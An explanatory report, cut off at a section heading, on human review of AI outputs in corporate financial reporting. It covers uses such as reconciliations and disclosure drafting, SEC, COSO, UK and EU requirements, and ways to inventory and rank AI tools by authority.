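# Human review of AI outputs in external financial reporting

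## External financial reporting and where AI enters it

External financial reporting is the publication of financial statements, notes and accompanying commentary for people outside a company, chiefly investors, lenders and regulators. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of the work behind these reports. Staff ask it accounting questions, use it to read contracts and match transactions, and start from its drafts when they write disclosures. In a documented human review, a competent person checks an AI output and leaves enough evidence for someone else to see what they checked, found and decided. This review matters because executives are still accountable for the published figures, even when AI helped produce them.

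### From a sale to a published figure

Suppose a subsidiary of a listed US company signs a $600,000 contract to deliver a machine and service it for two years. Someone first has to read the contract and work out what the company has promised, because the accounting depends on it. Say $480,000 of the price is for the machine, which the company earns on delivery, and $120,000 is for the servicing, which it earns month by month. If the machine arrives on 1 October, by 31 December the company has earned $480,000 for the machine and $15,000 for three months of servicing, so its revenue from the contract for the year is $495,000. The other $105,000 is a liability, because the company still owes the customer the rest of the servicing.

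An accountant records all this as journal entries, the dated debits and credits that make up the general ledger, the company's master record. After the period ends, the accounting team closes the books. They reconcile the ledger by comparing it with another record, such as a bank statement, and explaining the differences. They post adjustments, including the $15,000 of servicing. They also estimate amounts that can't be known yet. If the customer hasn't paid, for example, they estimate how much of the $600,000 the company will never collect.

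The next step is consolidation, in which group accountants combine the subsidiaries' ledgers, translate foreign currencies and remove sales between companies in the same group. Our $495,000 becomes part of a single revenue line in the income statement. A note to the statements explains how the company splits prices between machines and servicing. Executives explain why revenue went up in the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the commentary that US companies publish alongside the statements.

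Staff accountants prepare the entries behind a reported number, and a manager or the controller, who runs the accounting department, reviews them. The chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) certify the report. An independent audit firm gives an opinion on the financial statements and notes. It also reads management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) for inconsistencies with the statements but doesn't audit it. Federal law gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, authority over the accounting and auditing standards for public companies (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, 2025). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms.

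### Misstatements and the controls against them

If the accountant had missed the servicing clause and booked all $600,000 on delivery, revenue would be $105,000 too high. That misstatement would be material if it were large or important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. In March 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins applied the same idea to disclosures about AI. Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* summarises the test in his speech as whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important. An error of $105,000 probably isn't material for a company with billions in sales, but even a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

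Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of processes a company runs to give reasonable assurance that its published financial statements are reliable. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no set of controls catches everything.

Some of these controls are preventive, which means they stop errors before they enter the records. For example, accounting software may refuse to post a journal entry until a second person approves it. Detective controls find errors that are already in the records. Examples include a monthly bank reconciliation and a manager's comparison of servicing revenue with the number of machines under contract. That comparison might well have exposed the missing clause.

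A person who approves an AI-prepared journal entry before it posts is performing a preventive control. Sampling last month's entries after the software has posted them is a detective control, and an error stays in the ledger until a sample includes it. Either control can protect investors, but a detective control has to catch errors before the company publishes its financial statements.

### What finance teams use AI for

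In December 2026, the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant issued a statement on AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Kurt Hohl, the office's head, wrote the statement, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the statement, as reported in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), companies mostly use AI for accounting research and document review, and some have begun to build it into the close, consolidation and internal controls.

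Accounting research happens early in producing a reported figure. An accountant describes the machine contract to an AI tool and asks which rules govern the servicing element. Reading contracts is a closely related use. An error at this stage carries into every later stage. COSO, the US private-sector body whose internal control framework most listed US companies use, gives an example in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). A legal department sponsors an assistant that extracts key clauses from contracts, and the department limits it to approved classes of document. Before the assistant handles a new type of clause in production, staff pilot the new version side by side with the old process.

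During the close, AI matches transactions, investigates differences and prepares entries. Jake Shuster, CFO of the private healthcare company Garner Health, told CFO Upside that the company runs bank reconciliations and monthly close processes through Anthropic's Claude (*Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*). Garner has nearly 750 employees and four people in accounting. COSO describes a more autonomous arrangement in which AI agents (systems that carry out several steps in company software with little human input) pull ledger balances, run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks and compile a package for a person to review. Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of the software company Aptitude, told CFO Upside that he would want a human approval step for AI-prepared journals before considering anything more autonomous.

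Companies also use AI for estimates, which cannot be checked against a bank statement. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reports that a survey by the accounting firm BDO found AI in use for the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, describes a bank whose financial reporting relied on AI-enabled valuations from an outside provider, with no defined way to get assurance over them. The consulting and audit firm RSM says that AI can affect the accounts without posting a single entry, by shaping data or assumptions that flow into them. A sales forecast that a marketing team produced with AI could end up in an impairment test, the calculation of whether an asset is still worth its recorded value, even if no one in accounting has used an AI tool.

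Drafting is the last step in the reporting process and gets the most press coverage. The law firm KJK, summarising an October 2025 Wall Street Journal article, says that the chipmaker ON Semiconductor uses generative AI to draft large parts of its financial reports. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was piloting its own system for first drafts of the financial statements in its SEC filings.

### How common these uses are

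Survey figures for AI use in finance vary widely depending on who ran the survey and what they counted. KPMG surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March 2026, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million, and put active AI use across the finance function at 75%, up from 30% in 2024. Technology and financial services companies made up 58% of the sample, which KPMG acknowledges pushes the adoption figures up. The questions also changed in scope between the two surveys, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

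WICPA's *Only 3% of finance leaders are skeptical of future AI payoffs* (2026) reports even higher adoption, at 97% of 102 finance leaders at investor-backed companies surveyed by an accounting software firm. Yet Accounting Seed's *The State of AI in Accounting* (2026), also from a software vendor, found in a survey of 128 respondents that only 16% of finance teams use AI in day-to-day accounting, while 63% are exploring it. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the survey questions. A CFO who summarises emails with a chatbot can truthfully report that the finance function uses AI, even if staff still post journal entries by hand.

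There are fewer figures for particular uses. KPMG found 76% of organisations using AI in financial planning, but planning is largely internal work. In a January 2026 survey of 500 finance professionals for the software vendor Yooz, described in the Star-Telegram, reporting and analytics was the most common use of AI, at 43%. That category includes internal dashboards as well as written narrative. None of these figures separates out contract reading, reconciliations, journal entries or accounting estimates. The SEC's description is a better guide to the balance among those uses, though it has no percentages.

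In early 2026, the research firm Forrester surveyed 1,279 people who were responsible for financial operations or had influence over them. On average, AI supported 63% of core finance workflows for simple or pre-configured tasks, while 11% of workflows ran autonomously with minimal human input. KPMG's respondents appear further along, with 537 of the 1,013 at least scaling up their use of agentic AI. Both findings can be right, because a company may run agents across its finance department and still have a person approve most of what they prepare.

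### Why generative AI needs different controls

Finance departments automated many tasks before generative AI arrived. In robotic process automation, a software bot follows written rules, such as "post the entry if the supplier, invoice number and amount match the purchase order." The same input always gives the same result, and a reviewer can read the rule to see why.

Generative AI produces text, code or other content from patterns it learned in training. A language model builds its answer one fragment at a time, usually picking each fragment at random from a weighted set of likely ones. Two accountants who submit the machine contract with identical instructions may therefore get different splits between machine and servicing. In a 2026 survey of 270 CFOs by the software vendor Datarails, 56% said AI had given team members different answers to the same prompt on the same data, as ITPro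 reports in *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*.

The errors can also be hard to see. A bot that meets an invoice outside its rules will usually stop and flag an exception. A language model will usually produce an answer anyway, in good prose, perhaps citing a nonexistent paragraph of an accounting standard. Reviewers therefore lose a familiar clue, since a junior colleague who hasn't understood a contract tends to write a muddled memo. Two-thirds of the CFOs Datarails surveyed named confident answers based on incorrect data as their most common frustration with AI. COSO advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation.

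Vendors update their AI models, sometimes without visible notice to the customer, and the company changes its prompts and the documents the tool searches. Good test results from January may therefore not reflect how the tool performs in March. A bot's rules can change too, but ordinarily someone at the company has to change them.

Any automation can repeat a mistake. If an AI tool missed the servicing clause in 400 contracts like the one above, it would overstate revenue by $42 million, and an error that was trivial in one contract could become material. A faulty bot would cause the same overstatement, but its owner could find the bad rule and list every entry it affected. A language model might misread the clause in one style of contract and read it correctly in another, which makes the affected items much harder to trace.

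Staff can start using a chatbot without asking the IT department, but a review process covers only known uses. In a July paper on corporate controllers, KPMG (2026) reports that most finance organisations can manage the AI they know of but have no reliable way to account for everything in use, including automated workflows that employees build on their own.

### Human in the loop and human oversight

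People in the field often use "human in the loop" and "human oversight" interchangeably. Here, human in the loop means that a person must check or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Human oversight is the wider duty to design, monitor and correct an AI system, whether or not anyone checks each output.

COSO gives an example that combines a human in the loop with broader oversight. A company sets up an AI agent to post reconciling entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. A person reviews everything else, so those items have a human in the loop. The automatic entries don't, but people still oversee them. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, staff sample the entries after a change, and someone monitors the agent for shifts in behaviour. The safety of the automatic entries depends on how well the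 company chose and tested the threshold.

Published definitions of the narrower term, "human in the loop", differ somewhat. Financial Executives International (FEI, 2026), an association of finance leaders, defines it in the announcement of its ICFR framework as human intervention at strategic decision points to validate outputs and manage uncertainty about the model. COSO uses it for anything from full re-performance of the AI's work to risk-based sampling of exceptions. An investor or auditor therefore still has to ask what the person checks, and when, if a company reports a human in the loop. In KPMG's survey, a third of organisations said they were responding to concerns about AI by increasing "human-in-the-loop oversight", a label that merges the two ideas.

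A third phrase, "human-in-the-lead," comes from a Board member of the PCAOB, the audit regulator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, remarks to an advisory group in the fall of 2025, the member asked how to keep people involved as companies adopt AI, and suggested that this phrase might be better than "human in the loop." The member was not speaking for the full Board, was talking mainly about auditors, and did not define the phrase. The change from "loop" to "lead" suggests a worry that approval alone is too passive a role. A person can be in the loop by clicking "approve" on a finished reconciliation, but leading the work would presumably mean deciding what the AI should do and forming a view of the answer.

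## What laws, regulators and control frameworks require

No law in the US, the UK or the European Union requires a person to check an AI output in a company's accounts simply because AI produced it. The legal duties are more general. US-listed companies must keep accurate records, run controls that give reasonable assurance over their financial statements, and report every year on whether those controls work. If a company lets a language model split the price of the machine contract, it needs a way to know the split is right. For most companies today, that means having a competent person check it.

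Only some of these sources are legally binding. The SEC can take a company to court for breaking a statute or an SEC rule. Remarks by SEC staff show how the agency's accountants interpret the rules, but they don't create new ones. COSO's guidance on generative AI is voluntary. A controller who hears that "the SEC requires a human in the loop" should ask whether the speaker means a statute, an SEC rule, staff remarks or COSO's guidance.

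### Accurate books and working controls

The oldest US duty is in section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress added it in 1977, after companies had hidden bribes in their accounts, but it covers ordinary transactions too. The text is in the SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions*. Its first part requires a company to keep books and records that "accurately and fairly reflect" its transactions in reasonable detail. Congress made no exception for entries that software prepares. If an AI tool books all $600,000 of the machine contract on delivery, the ledger is wrong, just as it would be if an accountant had made the same entry.

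Under the second part, the company must have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that management authorises transactions and access to assets, that the records are good enough to prepare financial statements from, and that the company compares its recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

Nothing in that list requires a person to approve each entry. Management's authorisation can be "general or specific", so a company may approve a whole class of routine transactions in advance. It could therefore use something like the reconciling agent in COSO's example, which posts high-confidence matches automatically. The company still needs controls around the agent that give reasonable assurance, which Congress defined as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

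A company can violate section 13(b)(2) without meaning to. A separate provision forbids individuals to knowingly circumvent the company's controls or knowingly falsify a record. A manager who knows that company policy calls for a check of AI-prepared entries, but approves 200 of them without opening them, could be liable under that provision.

### The yearly assessment of internal control

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, builds on those duties. According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, each annual report must contain an internal control report. In that report, management states that it is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) and assesses whether ICFR was effective at the end of the fiscal year. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on ICFR.

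Management can't call internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) effective if it finds even one material weakness. In 2007 the SEC defined that term in its rules as a control deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

The definition depends on what could happen. Suppose the company gives contract reading to an AI tool in June, its accountants stop reading the contracts, and no error has come to light by December. Management still has to consider whether the tool could plausibly misread enough contracts to cause a material misstatement, and whether anyone would notice before publication. The lack of known errors helps management's case only if somebody has looked hard enough to find any. The company may also need to disclose the switch to AI, because companies must report each quarter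 any change that has materially affected their ICFR or is reasonably likely to.

The SEC's 2007 *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* is the nearest thing to an official answer on how much checking is enough. It sets out a "top-down, risk-based" evaluation. Management starts from the financial statements and identifies where a material misstatement could arise. It then identifies the controls that address those risks and gathers evidence that they work. It doesn't have to test every control in the company.

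The amount of evidence management needs depends on how large a misstatement could be and how likely the control is to fail. A control is more likely to fail if it is complex, has changed recently, or depends heavily on its operators' judgment or competence. The Commission wrote this long before generative AI, but the same factors readily apply to AI tools. A tool that matches bank receipts to invoices, and whose settings haven't changed all year, needs less evidence than one that drafts the assumptions for an impairment test and had a model update in November.

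An evaluation that follows the SEC's guidance is one way to satisfy its rule, but management may choose another. *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control* (Posner, 2007) highlights the Commission's view that reasonableness isn't an "absolute standard of exactitude" and can support more than one conclusion. Two companies could therefore review the same AI tool differently and both comply. One might have an accountant re-read every contract above $500,000, while the other tests the tool on a large sample each month.

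### What SEC staff said before December 2026

SEC staff have applied these older duties to AI mainly in conference remarks. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, highlighted two safeguards, risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting*, 2025). The second is hard to achieve with a language model, because a company can log the prompt, the documents and the answer, but the log won't fully show why the model produced that answer.

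By the start of 2026, the emphasis had moved to expertise. According to EY's quarterly summary *SEC in Focus* (2026), SEC staff stressed that companies need a governance structure with people who know enough to set AI strategy and policy. They also wanted auditors to consider a company's use of AI when assessing risk.

On 4 June 2026 Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, told a conference at the University of Southern California why the SEC staff weren't planning detailed rules. Dusza said the tools were too varied and the field was changing too fast for anything "prescriptive or definitive" (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). For now, companies could use COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance on ICFR. Dusza added that the office might issue a set of reminders in the coming months.

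Dusza said the staff worried that outside service providers may build AI into systems a company relies on for its accounts, and that management may not know what those systems are or what assurance it can get over them. Another concern was that the volume of data AI consumes, in training and in operation, makes it hard to establish that the data are reliable. Dusza also asked whether management was keeping up with AI use across its organisation. Traditionally, a small group of people could change a financial reporting system, but companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment, so a risk assessment from January may be out of date by spring.

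### The December 2026 statement

The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published reminders in "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold", apparently on 3 December 2026.

In the title, as in SEC documents, "superintelligence" (often shortened to SI) just means AI. AI researchers usually keep the word for hypothetical systems that far outperform people at almost everything. A September 2026 executive order deals with what federal agencies call the technology, according to a summary on the page of Intelligize's *SEC's AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership*. The SEC (2024) has since updated its own web page to describe an SI Task Force and a Chief SI Officer. President Trump has also said that the agency plans to make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term* (Bramwell, 2026).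 The change of name doesn't alter a finance team's duties, but a search of the SEC's website for "artificial intelligence" could miss the statement.

Hohl begins with the benefits of AI, saying in lines carried by Targeted News Service that it is reshaping business "with unprecedented speed" as companies move from experiments to widespread use. If companies use it responsibly, it can improve the quality, speed and reliability of the information investors get, according to the Turkish news report *SEC Baş Muhasebecilik Ofisi, yapay zekada insan sorumluluğunu vurguladı*. It can also help companies spot unusual transactions.

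Hohl identifies four features of AI that can lead to error or fraud. A Chinese business news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), lists them as opacity, probabilistic outputs, adaptation over time and the ability to act autonomously. According to the Turkish report, Hohl describes a "black box" that poses different risks from older information technology. Hohl still considers existing law and control frameworks sufficient, and expects management to use those frameworks to govern the new tools.

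According to Hohl, management is responsible for the accuracy of the financial statements and the effectiveness of ICFR, and it cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. If the AI tool that misread the servicing clause came from an outside supplier whose contract promised 99% accuracy, the company might be able to sue the supplier, but it would still be responsible for the misstatement. The same applies to a valuation from an outside provider that uses AI in its model, the situation Dusza raised in June.

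Hohl also comes closer than earlier SEC staff to describing how much human review a company needs. According to 观点新媒体, Hohl says companies should increase manual review until a system's reliability is sufficiently proven, and may then gradually reduce real-time human verification of each output. They must keep human oversight, and management remains responsible for the system's design, deployment, outputs and monitoring.

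A company that relied on a contract-reading tool from the first day, with no testing and no extra review, would be acting against the chief accountant's advice. The same would be true of a company that tested the tool thoroughly, stopped checking individual contracts and then never monitored it again. A company that checks every output for six months, measures the errors and then moves to sampling is doing roughly what Hohl describes. It still has to decide what counts as proof of reliability and defend that decision to its auditor.

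Hohl's strongest language is about over-reliance on AI tools, which Hohl called a failure of human accountability, according to 观点新媒体. The Turkish report has a shorter version of the same idea, that there must always be a human behind the numbers. Because Hohl accepts a reduction in item-by-item checks, this is better read as a point about who answers for the figures than as a requirement for someone to approve each one.

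观点新媒体 describes the statement as part of SEC guidance, which could mislead readers about its status. A statement from the chief accountant is a staff view, not a rule, and it has less standing than the 2007 guidance, which the commissioners approved. Companies will probably still follow it, because a company that relied heavily on an untested tool after the chief accountant publicly warned against it would struggle to persuade anyone that prudent officials would have been satisfied.

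The statement is also consistent with earlier remarks by SEC Chairman Paul Atkins. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of their tools and that the SEC won't dictate which models they use. Atkins has been more specific about human involvement in the SEC's own work. In a March 2026 speech (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*), he called human interaction imperative "at every stage" of the agency's risk assessment programme and ruled out enforcement action based solely on an algorithm. That commitment covers how the SEC treats suspected wrongdoers, who have a right to due process. It does not require companies to involve people in their own accounting work, such as bank reconciliations.

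In July 2024 PCAOB staff published a summary of conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Much of the use it described was for administrative work, research and first drafts, and firms expected the people using the tools to remain responsible for the results. The summary set no requirements. It is still cited, but it describes practice in mid-2024, before companies began letting AI agents run parts of the close.

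### COSO's guidance on generative AI

SEC rules require management to assess ICFR against a suitable, recognised framework, usually COSO's 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*. COSO's guidance on generative AI, published on 23 February 2026, supplements that framework without replacing any of it. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* says that the guidance works best as an extension of the 2013 framework and shouldn't be treated as a "prescriptive rulebook". KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the guidance as applicable to all entities, which would include unlisted companies.

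COSO applies the five components and 17 principles of its existing framework to generative AI. The first component, the control environment, covers matters such as an acceptable-use policy, staff training and regular reports to the board. Under risk assessment, a company first asks whether generative AI is the right tool, because rule-based software may be more reliable for the job. It then considers what could go wrong, and does so again when a vendor changes the model, ideally before the change affects operations.

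Control activities are the checks themselves, including human review. Information and communication covers records of prompts, sources and model versions, and warnings to users about a tool's limits. Monitoring, the last component, is how the company finds out that a tool's performance has declined. COSO also sorts AI uses into eight capability types, from data extraction to human–AI collaboration, and sets minimum control expectations for each. It provides a six-step roadmap for getting started: govern, inventory, assess, design, implement and monitor.

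COSO says controls should require human corroboration in proportion to the risk, but it lists human review as one of five approaches for getting reliable results. The others are testing the AI on prepared data, comparing its answers with those of other models or rule-based software, monitoring its outputs for anomalies, and having a third party validate it. A company chooses a combination to suit the risk and the tool. For high-impact work, COSO suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

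COSO defines AI reliance as management depending on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. In its example, an AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. COSO doesn't count it as reliance if the person responsible for the control re-performs all or a sample of the matches and documents the review.

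Both versions have a "human in the loop" who approves the result, but they differ in whether that person looked at anything besides the AI's answer. When the company relies on the AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for other ICFR controls. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. When it doesn't rely on the AI, it can keep proportionately less. A manager's quick approval may therefore create more work for the company, which then has to prove that the AI works.

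### The UK

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to keep adequate accounting records and prohibits its directors from approving the accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. The Act doesn't mention AI. A director could reasonably draw assurance from a well-tested system, but must still make that judgment personally.

The UK's nearest counterpart to section 404 is Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes. The revised provision applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, so companies with a December year-end will make their first declarations in early 2027. The board must describe how it monitored and reviewed its risk management and internal controls. It must also declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any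 that weren't.

Provision 29 is wider than section 404 because it covers operational and compliance controls as well as those over reporting. It is weaker because a company can depart from the Code's provisions if it gives its reasons ("comply or explain"), and because no outside auditor has to give an opinion on the declaration.

Each board decides which of its controls are material. In its guidance on the Code, the FRC suggests that boards consider controls over external reporting that could influence investors, and over technology risks such as AI. If a company uses AI to estimate its largest provision, the human review of that estimate could well be a material control. The board would then have to say publicly whether the review worked. In June 2025, the FRC also published more detailed guidance on AI for auditors, but it didn't prescribe a review procedure for the companies they audit.

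### The EU and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which is probably why it comes up so often in discussions of finance. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

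These requirements would make a decent specification for reviewing an AI-prepared estimate, but they don't apply to preparing accounts as such. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component in one, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Preparing financial statements, reconciling ledgers and drafting disclosures are not on the list.

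AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, and a bank might use the resulting scores in its estimate of loan losses. Article 14 would cover the scoring system because of the harm it can do to loan applicants. Accounting law would still govern the work of the accountants who turn the scores into a figure in the accounts.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Article 14 doesn't cover the ordinary preparation of accounts, whichever date applies.

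Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. It is debatable whether a company's management commentary counts as this kind of text. If it does, a company that documents its human review and has someone take editorial responsibility would not have to label the commentary as AI-generated.

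The main EU duty for the accounts themselves is in the Accounting Directive, which makes members of a company's management and supervisory bodies collectively responsible for ensuring that the company draws up and publishes its financial statements properly. As in the US and the UK, the law holds people responsible and lets them decide how to check the work.

| Source | Status | What it means for AI outputs |
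|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 13(b)(2) | Binding US law | Records must be accurate and controls must give reasonable assurance, whoever or whatever prepares the entries |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 and SEC rules | Binding US law | Management assesses ICFR every year, including controls that depend on AI |
| SEC guidance to management, 2007 | Commission interpretation, optional to follow | More evidence where the risk is higher |
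| SEC Chief Accountant's statement, December 2026 | Staff view | More manual review until reliability is proven, and permanent human oversight |
| SEC staff remarks, June 2026 | Staff view | No prescriptive rules for now |
| COSO guidance on generative AI, February 2026 | Voluntary | Human corroboration in proportion to risk |
| PCAOB staff paper, July 2024 | Historical staff summary | No requirements |
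| UK Companies Act 2006 | Binding UK law | Directors must be satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view |
| UK Code, Provision 29 | Comply or explain | The board declares whether material controls were effective, which may include controls over AI |
| EU Accounting Directive | Binding through national law | Directors are collectively responsible for the accounts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding EU law, with a proposed delay | Human oversight of high-risk systems, which don't include the ordinary preparation of accounts |

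### Principles or a clear standard

Any fixed number of AI-prepared entries to check would be wrong for most companies, though they might reasonably prefer a rule that gave them one. A 10% sample might be excessive for an AI that matches identical bank receipts, but reckless for one that interprets unusual contracts. The technology also changes faster than the SEC can write rules, as Dusza pointed out in June. Atkins has similarly said that the SEC won't "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow". Requiring a person to approve every output might even do harm, if managers clicked through thousands of approvals and companies stopped looking for better controls.

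Others object that principles leave companies guessing. In an article on COSO's guidance, Deloitte argues that organisations need an industrywide standard with a common language for governing AI. It cites figures that only 25% of organisations have fully implemented an AI governance programme and 21% have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap. The figures also don't show why the gap exists. Companies may be slow because they lack a standard, or because governance is tedious and they are already using the software.

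Other calls for clarity concern disclosure or auditing rather than how companies should review AI outputs. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended standard disclosures about AI, after finding that companies' reporting was "uneven and inconsistent". According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its impact. Sherman and Lewin (2025), in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*, also describe companies struggling to make consistent disclosures. A company could follow the committee's recommendations and still not know how to review an AI-prepared journal entry. In PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a Board member asked whether the audit regulator would lead the move to AI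 or "continue to lag behind it", but the subject was auditing.

The history of section 404 offers a better argument for the complaint. When companies first had to assess their internal controls, in 2004, the SEC had given management little detailed guidance. Many companies fell back on the PCAOB's standard for auditors, and they documented and tested far more than they needed to. The 2007 guidance was partly a response to that. Something similar could happen with AI. If companies don't know what counts as adequate review, they may do whatever their audit firm asks for, and one firm may ask for much more than another.

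The case for principles is therefore strongest on how much to review, which depends on the tool and the risk, and weaker on what evidence to keep. A list of the minimum records for an AI-assisted control would go out of date more slowly than a sampling rate, and companies wouldn't each have to negotiate their own. COSO's definition of reliance partly meets this need because it includes a short list of evidence, but auditors don't have to accept it. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence. That agreement is best reached before the AI tool starts preparing entries, because a company with a December year-end can't go back in January and record which version of the model was running in March.

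## Sorting AI uses from drafting support to judgment replacement

How much checking an AI output needs depends largely on how much of the decision the AI has made. In drafting support, AI prepares material and a person forms the conclusion independently. In judgment replacement, the company adopts the AI's conclusion without a person reaching one independently. These working terms aren't legal categories. The SEC's rules don't ban judgment replacement as such, and it may be sensible for a $900 electricity bill. But a company needs to know where it is happening, because approval by someone who never formed a view gives little protection against a wrong answer.

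### Building the inventory

A company can't sort AI uses it doesn't know about, so it starts with an inventory. The inventory should list uses rather than tools, because one accountant may use a chatbot to shorten emails while a colleague asks the same chatbot whether a contract contains a lease.

COSO suggests recording each AI use's capability type, owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and importance. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* adds which decisions the AI influences and how people review its outputs. Deloitte also suggests linking each use to the key controls and assertions it affects. An assertion is a claim built into a reported figure, such as the claim that recorded sales happened.

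KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) predates most of today's AI agents, but its advice on where to look for AI is still useful. It suggests asking the people who run each process whether they have automated any manual work, and whether the automation makes predictions without them. Someone who wouldn't call a forecasting add-in AI might still answer yes. It also suggests asking human resources whether any department wants to hire a prompt engineer, and asking whoever accounts for software costs about spending on AI.

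AI inside vendors' products is easy to miss because a routine update can add it to a ledger system the company bought years ago. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026) reports that many organisations would rather use AI built into their existing platforms than pay for standalone tools, so this part of the inventory will probably grow. Deloitte extends the search to unapproved AI at service organisations, which could include an outside payroll processor.

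COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find unapproved tools inside the company. According to KPMG, chief accounting officers mostly see unauthorised use as an attempt to work faster, not as misconduct, and they respond by making the approved tools more appealing. That attitude should also make the surveys more accurate, since employees who expect punishment have a reason not to report a tool. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), an article from the accounting firm Crowe, recommends including tools that began as productivity aids if they now touch reconciliations or the close.

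KPMG says outside auditors have started asking companies whether AI is involved in financial reporting, and some include the question in quarterly attestations. Finance leaders also told KPMG that building a catalogue of AI uses is easier than staffing the team that reviews it.

If a company's inventory shows AI only in emails and meeting notes, it is probably incomplete. BDO's *Beyond adoption* surveyed 200 finance leaders, and 99% said their organisation uses AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews. "Inform" could cover quite minor uses, and BDO sells audit services. Even so, only 49% said they had the documentation and processes to substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs.

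### How much authority the AI has

The next step is to rank each use by how much authority it gives the AI. Kenneth Paqvalén, the CFO who wanted a human approval step for AI-prepared journals, told CFO Upside that analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal for approval and acting autonomously carry different risks and need different controls. Splitting the first category, analysing data, into retrieval and drafting gives a five-level scale.

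For the $600,000 machine contract discussed earlier, an AI tool that only retrieves or summarises would find the servicing clause. A tool that drafts would write up the clause in a memo, and one that recommends would propose allocating $120,000 of the price to the servicing. A tool might also prepare the journal entry for an accountant to approve, or post the entry without approval.

KPMG's 2024 guide reproduces a coarser scale from the research firm Gartner, which runs from "support" through "augment" to "automate". "Augment" covers both cases where a machine suggests and a human decides and cases where those roles are reversed, a large difference for anyone who has to sign the accounts.

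The five-step scale is practical because companies can enforce it through software permissions, for example by withholding posting rights from an AI tool. Many companies already set their main limit on AI use near the top of the scale. KPMG's 2026 paper says most finance leaders regard AI that supports human decisions as manageable, but see AI that independently executes controls as a challenge for current audit frameworks. It also says companies still largely keep AI out of journal entry processing and the core preparation of financial statements.

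That and BDO's 99% can both be true, though they seem to conflict. An AI tool may have no access to the ledger and still produce the growth forecast that determines whether a company writes off $10 million. The scale measures what the AI has permission to do, and is a poor measure of how much it influences what people do.

### COSO's eight capability types

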